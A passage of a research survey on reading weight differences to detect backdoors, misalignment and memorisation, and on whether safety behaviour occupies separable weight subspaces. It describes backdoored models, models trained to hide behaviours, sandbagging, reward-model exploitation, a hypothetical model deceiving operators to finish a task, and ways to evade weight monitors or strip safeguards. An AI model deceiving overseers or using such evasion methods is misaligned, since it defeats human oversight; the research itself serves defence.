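Weights can also be decomposed without learning the components one by one. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split MLP matrices into directions ordered by loss curvature and removed the flattest ones, without choosing a particular text to forget.

Computing the full Hessian of a large model is impossible in practice, so they used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature). For one weight matrix it requires only two averages over ordinary text. $A$ is the average of $aa^{\top}$, where $a$ is the input to the matrix, and $G$ is the average of $gg^{\top}$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. Let $v_j$ be the eigenvectors of $A$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$, and $u_i$ those of $G$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Then

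$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^{\top}Wv_j, \qquad \text{curvature along } u_iv_j^{\top} \approx \lambda_i\mu_j.$$

A pair $(u_i, v_j)$ has high curvature if inputs often point along $v_j$ and the loss is sensitive to changes along $u_i$. The edit keeps pairs in descending order of curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and sets $C_{ij}$ to zero for the rest. For example, if the $\lambda_i$ are 4 and 1 and the $\mu_j$ are 3 and 1, the four products $\lambda_i \mu_j$ are 12, 4, 3 and 1. Keeping 60% of the total means keeping only the first pair.

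Earlier work found that the loss is especially sharp around individual memorised examples. Each example is sharp in a different direction, however, so the directions that matter for memorised text can look flat when curvature is averaged over many texts. Suppose a shared direction has a curvature of 1 on each of 100 texts, while another has a curvature of 20 on a single memorised text and zero on the rest. Their average curvatures are 1 and 0.2, so the second direction looks flatter overall even though it matters most for that memorised text.

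The activations fit this account. At one layer of OLMo-2 7B, a model with public training data, memorised text activated the flattest half of the input directions 23.1% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the top 10% of directions 26% more strongly.

Merullo and colleagues edited two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25 and kept 60% of the curvature. They tested the edit on passages from the training data that the original model could continue word for word, and on historical quotations that it had also memorised. The table compares K-FAC with two other methods. BalancedSubnet uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to delete, and the other method removes the weakest singular vectors from selected matrices.

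| Method, OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited exactly (%) | Quotations recited exactly (%) | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.59 |
| Weakest singular vectors removed | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.49 |
| K-FAC | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.84 |

BalancedSubnet did much worse on quotations, which differ from the passages it was trained on. K-FAC generalised better, but so did removing singular vectors, which does not require measuring curvature. K-FAC had a clearer advantage on the 1-billion-parameter model, which recited 27.7% of quotations after the K-FAC edit, compared with 39.6%, though BalancedSubnet gave the lowest perplexity. Neither K-FAC nor the singular vector edit uses memorised examples to choose directions, but Merullo and colleagues used them to decide which layers to edit.

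An image model allowed a cleaner test, because 10% of its training images had been given random labels, which the model could learn only by memorising them. After the K-FAC edit, the model gave the memorised label for 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the correct label for 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

The language model did not improve in this way. Its perplexity rose by 20%, and the edit affected some abilities far more than others:

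| Type of task | Score after the K-FAC edit (% of original) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99 |
| Recalling facts from memory | 74–86 |
| Arithmetic | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16 |

The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%, while it hardly changed for common relations such as a country's largest city. In one mathematics problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but concluded that 20 + 80 + 160 is 220. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised its arithmetic or calculates with precise mechanisms that it uses on few texts, since K-FAC would rank both as flat.

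The edit therefore separates widely used directions from rarely used ones, and only some of the rarely used ones store memorised text. The edit is also unlikely to remove the kind of misalignment Nadaf studied, because the misalignment directions he measured had more curvature than random ones.

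## Reading weight differences to see what training taught

People who test a backdoored model without knowing the trigger will probably notice nothing. Many activation-based methods have the same problem, because they need data in which the hidden behaviour occurs. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) cites a benchmark that tested how well sparse autoencoders detect a given concept. The autoencoders' F1 score, which is 1 for perfect detection, fell from 0.70 to 0.24 when the share of texts with the concept fell from half to 1%. The weight difference contains the change whether or not anyone has triggered the behaviour, and researchers have developed several ways to read this difference.

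### Watching the directions that training changed most

Zhong and Raghunathan's method needs a fine-tuned model and the base model it came from, but none of the training data. In each layer it uses the two matrices that write to the residual stream, the output matrices of the attention part and of the MLP. It takes the singular value decomposition of each matrix's weight difference and keeps the 20 strongest write directions, which gives 40 per layer. While the model runs, a monitor measures how closely the stream $h$ at each token lines up with each direction $u$:

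$$\cos(h,u) = \frac{h^{\top}u}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}.$$

The monitor records the lowest and highest values for each direction on ordinary conversations, and flags any input that produces a value outside this range. For example, if ordinary conversations give values between $-0.12$ and $0.15$, the monitor flags an input with a token that gives $0.40$. The range then widens to include $0.40$, so the monitor may not flag a second prompt with the same trigger.

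A simple case shows why the strongest singular vectors might reveal a backdoor. Suppose training adjusts a matrix repeatedly on a single input $v$. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output at step $t$, the total change is

$$\Delta W = -\eta\Big(\sum_t g_t\Big)v^{\top},$$

which has rank one however many steps there are. Prompts that contain the same trigger are not identical, but they have something in common, and the changes they cause can add up along a few directions.

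The rate of false alarms falls as the monitor processes more conversations. If a new conversation is no different in kind from the previous $n-1$, its value on each direction is equally likely to hold any rank among the $n$ values, so it is the highest or lowest with probability $2/n$. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. A change in how people use the model would break this assumption and could raise the rate.

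Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors that switch off refusal, and on models that other researchers had trained to forget a topic or to stop producing harmful content. For the second group, they used questions about the forgotten or blocked content instead of triggers.

| Model | Flagged from the prompt alone (%) | Flagged by the end of the answer (%) | False alarms on ordinary conversations (%) |
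|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, LoRA, several alternative triggers | 27.27 | 66.67 | 0.24 |
| Backdoor, LoRA, four other designs | 96.97–100 | 100 | 0.20–0.42 |
| Backdoor, full fine-tuning, three designs | 93.06–100 | 93.33–100 | 0.56–0.60 |
| Backdoor, reinforcement learning | 99.74 | 99.81 | 0.70 |
| Trained to forget Harry Potter | 86.00 | 91.00 | 1.79 |
| Trained to forget hazardous biology and hacking | 34.17 | 36.21 | 0.74 |
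| Trained to block harmful content | 89.17 | 95.42 | 0.90 |

The paper's text gives a range of 93% to 100% for backdoors, which leaves out the first row. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the first row's result to trigger words, such as "2024" and "OpenAI", that also occur in ordinary conversation. When they trained a similar model with rarer trigger words, the share flagged from the prompt alone rose to 52.53%, but the share flagged by the end of the answer reached only 69.70%. Common trigger words therefore explain little of the shortfall that remains by the end of the answer, although the second model was also partly incoherent.

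For two of the fully fine-tuned designs, the monitor flagged every triggered prompt after 100 training steps, although the backdoors were not fully established until around step 250. On the five models trained by reinforcement learning, a rival method that uses only a model's outputs caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a false alarm rate of 2%. Removing the flagged directions from the activations restored some of the blocked behaviour in two of the three models trained to forget or block content. This suggests that the directions help produce the change in behaviour, but also means that an attacker could use them to undo safeguards.

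### Auditing released models

The same directions can show what a company emphasised in training. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarised the ten conversations with the highest similarity and the ten with the lowest. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen, two in Llama and one in OLMo. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The audit correctly identified Qwen as the heaviest emoji user but did not reveal the large gap between OLMo and Llama.

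All three models had directions for writing Midjourney prompts, which are instructions for an image generator. OLMo's training data are public, and a sample confirmed that about 0.1% of the examples concerned Midjourney. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the data but had no directions, and mathematics made up 4.8% to 7.7% but had only 1.5% of the directions. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data on a topic may not be enough to change a model's behaviour, and note that OLMo solves only 8.5% of the mathematics problems in GSM8K. If they are right, the number of directions on a topic is a poor guide to how much of the training data covers it, and any finding needs a behavioural test.

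This kind of audit can find only what occurs in the conversations. If none of them contains the trigger, the backdoor's direction may be among those under study, but no transcript will show what it does. The method also requires the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base model's, detection ranged from perfect to near chance.

### Comparing a training run with an "evil" direction

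Fierro and Roger look for one particular change instead of any change. They take an "evil" direction $w$, made from contrasting fine-tuning runs as for weight steering, and compare it with the weight difference $\tau$ of the run they want to check:

$$\cos(\tau,w) = \frac{\tau^{\top}w}{\lVert\tau\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}.$$

A cosine of 1 means the run moved the weights in exactly the evil direction, and 0 means it moved them at right angles to that direction. In a space with a million dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.001, so even a small positive value can be meaningful. But real training runs share changes that have nothing to do with misalignment, such as learning the format of an answer, so researchers have to compare the value with those of harmless runs.

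Fierro and Roger compared fine-tuning runs on datasets that cause emergent misalignment with runs on control datasets. They measured how similar each run's weight change was to "evil" directions in weight space, one built from answers to personality questions and others from the misaligning datasets. With a few exceptions, the similarity predicted which runs had used misaligning data. The direction from personality questions provides the stronger test, because the others may also share style or subject matter with the runs being tested.

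They describe this evidence as preliminary and are unsure how useful a single, possibly unreliable number would be in practice. A high value gives a developer a reason to test the model more closely, but doesn't show which behaviour to test for.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) gives an idea of how often a single number can fail, though it uses a different measure. Its monitor tracks how far a model has drifted along seven trait dimensions and uses this to predict the rate of emergent misalignment. The test covered 468 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from three datasets not used for calibration. A baseline that used only the size of the drift along one main axis classified 88.7% of them correctly but missed about 41 of the 217 dangerous ones (18.9%).

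There may also be no stable signature to detect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few aligned examples appeared to undo emergent misalignment mostly because response lengths differed. With equal lengths, the models could repeatedly become misaligned and aligned again. Their internal representations drifted back and forth throughout training, whichever way their behaviour was changing. Nadaf's attempt to block misalignment in the weight gradient failed, so a monitor that checked only for changes along the blocked directions could have missed the misalignment.

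### Training a model to describe its own changes

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents Diff Interpretation Tuning, a method that trains a single LoRA adapter to work with many fine-tuned versions of the same base model. When asked how it has changed, a fine-tuned model with the adapter attached answers in words.

To train the adapter, they first made fine-tuned models $M_i$ whose changes they knew, and paired each with a question $q_i$ and the correct answer $y_i$. They then froze these models and trained the adapter $A$ to minimise

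$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(M_i \oplus A;\; q_i,\, y_i\big),$$

where $\oplus$ means attaching the adapter and $L$ is the usual loss on the tokens of the answer. Within each experiment the question is always the same, so the adapter can't infer the answer from it. The only thing that differs from one example to the next is the fine-tuned model.

In the first experiment, each of 4,760 models had been trained to bring up one topic, such as American basketball, only if the prompt began with a particular code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 of these models and asked the other 100, without giving the code, what topic they had been trained on. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. Another language model that tried to guess the topic from 20 ordinary exchanges scored 1.38. The adapter still scored 4.58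 when the trigger was an invisible character at a random place in the prompt, although it had been trained only on models triggered by codes.

The second experiment used models trained on 100 news stories, all based on one headline that the stories never quoted. The adapter had to state the headline and scored 4.22 with Qwen3-4B and 4.56 with Gemma3-4B.

Neither adapter worked on the other's task. On Qwen3-4B, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics, about the same as with no useful adapter. A version trained to report the trigger code instead of the topic got none of 100 codes right on any of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that triggers may be inherently harder to recover. For example, a program can check a password against a scrambled copy, and someone reading the program can see what the password unlocks but not the password itself.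 They also don't know whether the adapter works from the changed weights or from the activations that these weights produce.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) generalised the method by using a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and more kinds of planted behaviour. They also added a training stage that favours accurate reports over invented ones. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that had been trained not to admit their hidden behaviours. An automated auditor with the adapter included the right behaviour among its ten guesses 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The adapter also helped expose seven of nine models that secretly complied with encrypted harmful requests, although its training had involved no encryption.

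These adapters often report behaviours that a model does not have. On two models that deliberately underperform, 33.0% of the answers described some form of deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8% of the answers from models with other hidden behaviours. When Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to the original model, many of its reports were behaviours from the adapter's training examples. They also found that a single steering vector in one layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports in a smaller model. Much of the relevant information therefore seems to be in the activations already, and the adapter helps the model put it into words.

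In both of these studies, researchers had planted the behaviours on purpose. For *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published. Most of these are a better match for unintended side effects. They measured how each model's answers to 1,523 safety prompts differed from those of its base model, and trained adapters to describe the change in 13 categories. Their adapter receives a layer's original output $W_0x$ and the added output $\Delta Wx$ separately, and on average it did better than an ordinary adapter, which receives only the layer's input $x$. The adapters also worked on new models and new categories. However, the final judgement of "safer" or "riskier" came mainly from the outputs of the original weights in late MLP layers. These outputs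 can still reflect the fine-tuning, because changes in earlier layers alter the inputs to later ones.

### Translating weight differences into tokens

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, use the same kind of singular vectors as Zhong and Raghunathan, but translate them into tokens instead of looking for conversations that activate them. Their method therefore needs no input that contains the trigger. They keep the four strongest write directions of each writing matrix and find the tokens that each direction would make more likely.

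The simplest translation, the logit lens, multiplies a direction $u$ by the unembedding matrix as if $u$ were already in the final stream. This ignores what later layers do to it. The J-lens first multiplies $u$ by a matrix $J_\ell$, which gives the average effect on the final stream of a small change at layer $\ell$:

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,u).$$

Suppose the unembedding vectors of "table" and "whale" are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the later layers swap the two coordinates. If training adds the direction $(1,0)$, the logit lens gives "table", while the J-lens gives "whale", the word the model will favour. A refined version, the J++-lens, estimates $J_\ell$ separately for groups of similar activations and gives less weight to the noisy groups.

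Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, including one that makes the model mention whales and one that makes it comply with harmful requests. They trained the harmful-request backdoor in two ways, giving six setups, and made an extra version of each that avoids the telltale words when there is no trigger. In 11 of these 12 settings, reading the weight difference through the J++-lens ranked a word for the hidden behaviour in the top ten of 72,558 tokens.

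They compared this method with two others that use ordinary text. One translates the average difference in activations between the two models, and the other lists the tokens that the fine-tuned model makes more likely. The table gives the best rank of a whale-related word, where 1 is the top of the list.

| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | No trace without trigger | Neurons reordered | Only reading matrices trained |
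|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

The failure in the last column occurs because training can change what a neuron responds to without changing what it writes. Suppose a neuron reads along $(1,0)$ and writes a vector $w$ that favours "whale". If the trigger puts $(0,1)$ into the stream, the neuron does not respond. Training can change its read direction to $(1,1)$, and the trigger will then make the neuron write $w$. This gives the model a whale backdoor without changing $w$. A method that subtracts only the writing matrices gets zero and has nothing to translate, so the ranks of 3,007 and 261 are essentially arbitrary. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor uses the same matrices, so it also misses this kind of change.

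Applying the lens to the reading matrices would not solve this, because their outputs go to neurons and attention heads, where directions do not correspond to tokens. Their read directions lie in the residual stream, but they show what a layer responds to. Petrowitsch and colleagues used them to search for triggers, ranking every token by how closely its activations match these directions. A trigger word came first or second in four of six models. In the other two, "hate" and "whale", words from the hidden behaviours, came first.

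Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Where the search had found the trigger, the controls ranked it highly too. The search therefore shows which words the model learned to recognize, and it takes a separate test to show whether a word changes the model's behavior. For the LoRA backdoor against refusal, the control ranked refusal words as highly as the backdoored model did, so one of the 11 successes reflects a change to refusal in general and not the backdoor.

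Reordering the neurons doesn't change the model's behaviour, but it makes the weight difference large in every direction, which hides the real change. Zhong and Raghunathan anticipated this attack and note that the unusually large weight difference would reveal it. Training a model to show no trace of its backdoor when the trigger is absent hides the backdoor from the other two methods instead, so an auditor has good reason to use both kinds of method.

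All these results come from one model with 4 billion parameters and one training run per backdoor. Between 20% and 50% of the training examples contained the backdoored behaviour. In a realistic attack the share could be much smaller, and the strongest singular vectors might then reflect only the legitimate training. The scoring also relies on knowing which words to look for, but a real auditor would have to notice them in a long list.

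### Recognised misalignment and actual misalignment

Fierro and Roger acknowledge that their monitor, like weight steering, may work only for kinds of misalignment that people can already recognise. They hope that a direction learned from obvious cases will also detect subtler ones. Researchers who train probes (classifiers trained on activations) have the same hope. It is unclear how far either method generalises.

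The other methods also depend on human judgement, but at different points. Adapters learn from behaviours that researchers have planted or measured. Singular vectors require no such examples and can reveal something nobody was looking for, as the Midjourney directions did, but a person or a language model still has to recognise which conversations or tokens matter. This is easy when a list of tokens begins with "whale", but a change that made a model slightly more willing to mislead its supervisors might produce only common words, which are harder to recognise as important.

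Reading weights does have one advantage over probes, because researchers can inspect a weight change as soon as training has made it. A probe can respond only when misalignment is active in the model's processing, which might not happen until the model is in use.

This advantage disappears if the misalignment comes from reasoning at run time. Suppose training makes a model better at planning and more determined to finish its tasks, and neither change resembles the evil direction. Later, the model learns that its operators are about to cancel a task, and works out that it could finish by deceiving them. Comparing weights would miss this because training never moved them in a direction that represents deception, but a probe might still detect the deception as it happens.

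Fierro and Roger think that this could become a serious problem with widely superintelligent systems, but they don't think it rules out the approach. They expect most serious forms of misalignment before then to leave a mark in the weights. In some accounts of scheming, for example, training gradually strengthens slightly misaligned goals at the expense of ordinary good intentions, and the model then behaves well in training to protect those goals. That shift would be part of the weight difference, but a monitor might still fail to identify it. Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, a model that scores answers during training. With the adapter, the trained model admitted 16 of its 52 related behaviours, compared with two without it, but it never said that it was trying to get high scores, which was the aim behind all of them.

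## Whether safety behaviour can be separated from general ability

A weight edit can remove or protect a behaviour cleanly only if the weights behind that behaviour, however few, have little effect on anything else. Suppose a model's refusals depend on one weight, $a$, while its mathematics depends on both $a$ and another weight, $b$. Refusal is then concentrated in a single direction of weight space, but changing $a$ to alter refusals also changes the mathematics. Evidence that a behaviour is concentrated therefore doesn't establish its separability, the degree to which someone can remove it without a proportionate loss of other abilities. Much of the research on "safety subspaces" provides evidence only of concentration.

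### Defences that rely on a safety subspace

Fine-tuning often weakens refusals, and several defences assume that it does so by disturbing a small set of directions. They find these directions by subtracting a base model's weights from those of its aligned version, the version that developers have trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, who are not the group behind FORGE, call this difference $V$ and compute it for each layer. After someone has fine-tuned the aligned model with LoRA, they compare the update $\Delta W$ with

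$$C\,\Delta W, \qquad C = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert V\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$. If the two point in sufficiently different directions, $C\,\Delta W$ replaces the update. The replacement favours the write directions that alignment changed most.

After Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples and Safe LoRA was applied, its answers to harmful requests scored 1.06 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5. The best Safe LoRA settings changed about 11% of the layers in this model and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

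These results don't show that $V$ is specific to safety, since it also contains everything the model learned about following instructions. $C$ isn't a true projection, because it multiplies each write direction by $\sigma^2/\lVert V\rVert_F$, where $\sigma$ is the singular value of $V$ for that direction. If the singular values are 0.3 and 0.1, the factors are about 0.28 and 0.03, so the update shrinks in both directions. Safe LoRA may therefore work partly by undoing most of the fine-tuning in the layers it changes. *SafeMERGE* (2025) reports that most of the projected updates for Qwen-2 were identical whether the subspace was built from the base model or from a model trained on 500 safety examples. This is consistent with a common safety subspace, but also with the exact directions mattering little to the method.

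Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, strengthen the subspace before anyone fine-tunes the model. They take the singular value decomposition of the alignment update $\Delta W_{\text{align}}$, put its $k$ strongest write directions into the columns of $U_k$, and compute

$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{aligned}} + \alpha\,U_kU_k^{\top}\Delta W_{\text{align}}.$$

They first trained Llama 2 7B for safety on 65,600 examples. The six strongest directions of each matrix were enough to reproduce the resulting model's safety, so they chose $k=6$. With $\alpha = 1.25$, this part of the update becomes 2.25 times as strong. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests after further fine-tuning. The last column gives the results for SafeInst, a defence that mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data.

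| Fine-tuning data | No defence (%) | LoX (%) | SafeInst (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 32 | 9 | 4 |
| Examples that give the model an obedient identity | 84.3 | 42.3 | 14 |
| Harmful examples | 63 | 9 | 57 |

LoX hardly interfered with learning mathematics. Accuracy after fine-tuning was 36.5% with LoX and 37.1% without it. SafeInst did better than LoX on three of the five datasets, but it only works if the person doing the fine-tuning cooperates.

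Perin and colleagues also measured what share of the total weight change since the base model lay in the safety subspace. Fine-tuning lowered this share in every case, most of all in the models that lost the most safety. But the share would also fall if fine-tuning added unrelated changes elsewhere without altering the safety directions. The models also differed in how much safety training they had received, which could affect both measurements. The defence is better evidence that a few directions matter a great deal for safety, though it doesn't show that they matter only for safety.

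### Testing whether the subspace is specific to safety

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen 2.5. They used the same kind of subspace as LoX, taken from the alignment update. To get an update more specific to safety, they also trained base models only on safe answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers labelled for harm.

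They then fine-tuned the models further and split each new update $\Delta$ into two parts:

$$\Delta = P_k\Delta + (I-P_k)\Delta, \qquad P_k = U_kU_k^{\top}.$$

Parallel projection keeps the part in the candidate subspace, and orthogonal projection keeps the rest. The controls replaced $U_k$ with randomly chosen singular vectors of the same alignment update, or with the strongest singular vectors of a random matrix.

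One fine-tuning run used 20,000 mathematics problems, and another used 4,000 harmful answers. The subspace contained about the same share of each update's squared size, and the random subspaces contained about as much. This share grew in proportion to the number of directions. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should have contained a larger share of the harmful update than of the mathematical one.

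The directions did differ in their effect on behaviour. The table shows the results when Ponkshe and colleagues kept half the directions, either the strongest half or a random selection of singular vectors. The accuracy scores come from the mathematics run, and the harmfulness scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, come from the harmful run.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Strongest half / random half | Harmfulness, before → after | Strongest half / random half |
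|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.55 / 0.53 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 / 1.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.65 / 0.64 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 / 1.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.76 / 0.74 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 / 1.53 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.25 / 0.23 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 / 3.37 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.26 / 0.25 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 / 2.09 |

In every model, the strongest directions preserved more of both the useful and the harmful learning than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that a change of a given size along these directions has an unusually large effect on behaviour, whatever the model is learning. Restricting updates to these directions, or keeping updates out of them, would then control how much the model's behaviour changes, but not whether the change is useful or harmful.

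The table is still consistent with some specificity, since "alike" doesn't have to mean "equally". In Llama 2 7B, the strongest half preserved 52% of the rise in harmfulness and the random half only 21%, while the figures for the gain in accuracy were 60% and 50%. The advantage over random directions was larger for harm than for mathematics in four of the five models. This comparison is rough because the accuracy scores are rounded to two decimals.

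In a more realistic experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues mixed 20% harmful examples with 80% mathematics. They removed the part of the update that lay in the candidate subspace, hoping to remove the harm and keep the mathematics, but utility and harmfulness fell together. Removing the strongest directions reduced utility faster than removing random ones, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate, so targeting the subspace was no better than removing directions at random. The size of these effects is hard to check, because the paper's tables for this experiment are labelled as parallel projection and their scores rise as the number of directions grows.

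Some other subspace might still be specific to safety, so Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates with each other. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ contain perpendicular directions of length one for two subspaces with $k_1$ and $k_2$ dimensions, their overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert Q_1^{\top}Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)}.$$

The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. The overlap between the alignment and harmful updates was never the largest in any layer of any model, though they might be expected to share the most because they push safety in opposite directions. For the alignment subspaces in the main comparison, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. Both of those updates start from the same aligned model, so their shared directions may reflect that starting point.

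Ponkshe and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. No single layer of the smallest Qwen model separated safety from mathematics. A Llama model trained for safety with a different algorithm gave the same results. In two Qwen models, projection didn't reduce general knowledge or cause many refusals of harmless requests. They also found that activations for harmful prompts from two datasets were not consistently more similar to each other than to activations for mathematics problems.

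The experiments with safety-only training are less convincing because this training didn't make the models very safe. It lowered the harmfulness score of Llama 2 7B only from 4.27 to 3.54, while the official aligned version scored 1.74. A subspace taken from such an update may miss most of what makes a model refuse. Ponkshe and colleagues limit their claim to linear subspaces and accept that activation steering can control refusal in a particular model. They reject the stronger idea of a stable subspace that contains only safety.

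### How training can curve into sensitive directions

Null-space defences, such as the one in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025), try to stop fine-tuning from changing a model's weights along directions that matter for safety. Training on harmless data often damages refusals, even though a random step in a space of a billion weights has, on average, only a millionth of its squared length in any given subspace of 1,000 dimensions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes that training can begin at right angles to the sensitive directions and still curve into them.

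They define the sensitive directions using the Fisher information matrix $F$, which measures how quickly a model's answers to a set of safety-relevant prompts change as its weights change. For a small weight change $\Delta\theta$, the KL divergence between the old and new answers is about $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^{\top}F\Delta\theta$. Their argument requires three conditions: most of the curvature in $F$ lies in a few directions, the gradient of the fine-tuning loss starts almost perpendicular to those directions, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the gradient towards them as training proceeds.

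A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Let the fine-tuning loss be $L(a,b) = -a-ab$, starting from $(0,0)$, and let safety depend only on $b$. The gradient at the start is $(-1,0)$, so training at first increases only $a$. Once $a$ is positive, increasing $b$ also lowers the loss. After a short training time $t$, $a$ is about $t$ and $b$ is about $t^2/2$. If the damage to safety is $\tfrac12\lambda b^2$, it is about $\lambda t^4/8$, so doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

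In general, if $g$ is the initial gradient and $H$ is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, the weights move by

$$\theta(t)-\theta(0) = -t\,g + \tfrac12t^2Hg + \ldots$$

The first term contributes almost nothing along the sensitive directions, but the second can contribute a lot. The displacement along these directions grows with $t^2$, and the damage grows with the square of the displacement, so the damage grows with $t^4$. Springer and colleagues think this fourth-power law explains why safety can seem to fail suddenly after changing little at first.

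The law holds in the two-weight example, but the general proof has a gap. As written, it subtracts an error term of order $t^3$, which for small $t$ is larger than the $t^4$ term that is supposed to remain. Springer and colleagues describe the damage as inevitable, but it is inevitable only when all three conditions hold, and they didn't measure the third because it required too much computation. The theorem also doesn't cover every null-space defence. In the example, a defence that blocks changes to $b$ at every step keeps $b$ at zero however the loss curves. Such a defence could still fail if the sensitive directions change during training, but the theorem doesn't establish how much damage this would cause.

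Their experiments tested other parts of the theory. They estimated $F$ for each weight matrix from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions accounted for most of the curvature. Some concentration was guaranteed, because the estimate had 4,096 dimensions and an average built from 100 gradients can't have a rank above 100. But the curvature also fell off steeply within that limit.

They then fine-tuned two models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, $\Delta\theta^{\top}F\Delta\theta$, for each matrix. These are the harmfulness scores, again from 1 to 5:

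| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-3B, full / LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full / LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.24 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 / 1.10 | 2.15 / 2.07 |
| 100 random Alpaca instructions | 1.76 / 1.31 | 2.92 / 2.68 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 1.38 / 1.10 | 3.42 / 3.63 |
| 100 Alpaca instructions chosen to damage safety | 3.70 / 1.18 | 3.68 / 3.15 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 / 4.71 | 3.78 / 3.94 |
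| Bad medical advice | 3.65 / 2.46 | 3.86 / 3.92 |
| Harmful answers | 4.51 / 4.89 | 3.98 / 4.55 |

With full fine-tuning, the overlap score distinguished most of the damaging datasets from the benign ones, but not the specially chosen Alpaca instructions. With LoRA, it didn't clearly track harmfulness. The score also grows with the square of the update's size, so a dataset can score highly because it changes the weights more, even if the direction of the change is no worse. LoRA training on summaries or mathematics left Llama as safe as before, which is hard to reconcile with Springer and colleagues' statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. None of the experiments measured how harm grows during training, so the fourth-power law remains untested.

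### From recognising harm to refusing it

Guo, Chen and colleagues gave a more specific account of what fine-tuning damages in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026). They argue that a model learns to represent harmful content before safety training, which then teaches it to refuse in response to these representations. Harmless fine-tuning disturbs this learned response, which they call routing, but leaves the representations mostly intact.

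After extra safety training on 256 examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered none of the harmful requests in the test. Full fine-tuning on just 100 ordinary Alpaca instructions then raised the rate of unsafe answers to 85.7%. When the instructions were selected for having gradients that conflicted least with safety, the rate still rose to 54.2% with one selection method and 61.8% with another. Conflict between individual examples and safety therefore affects the amount of damage but isn't necessary for it.

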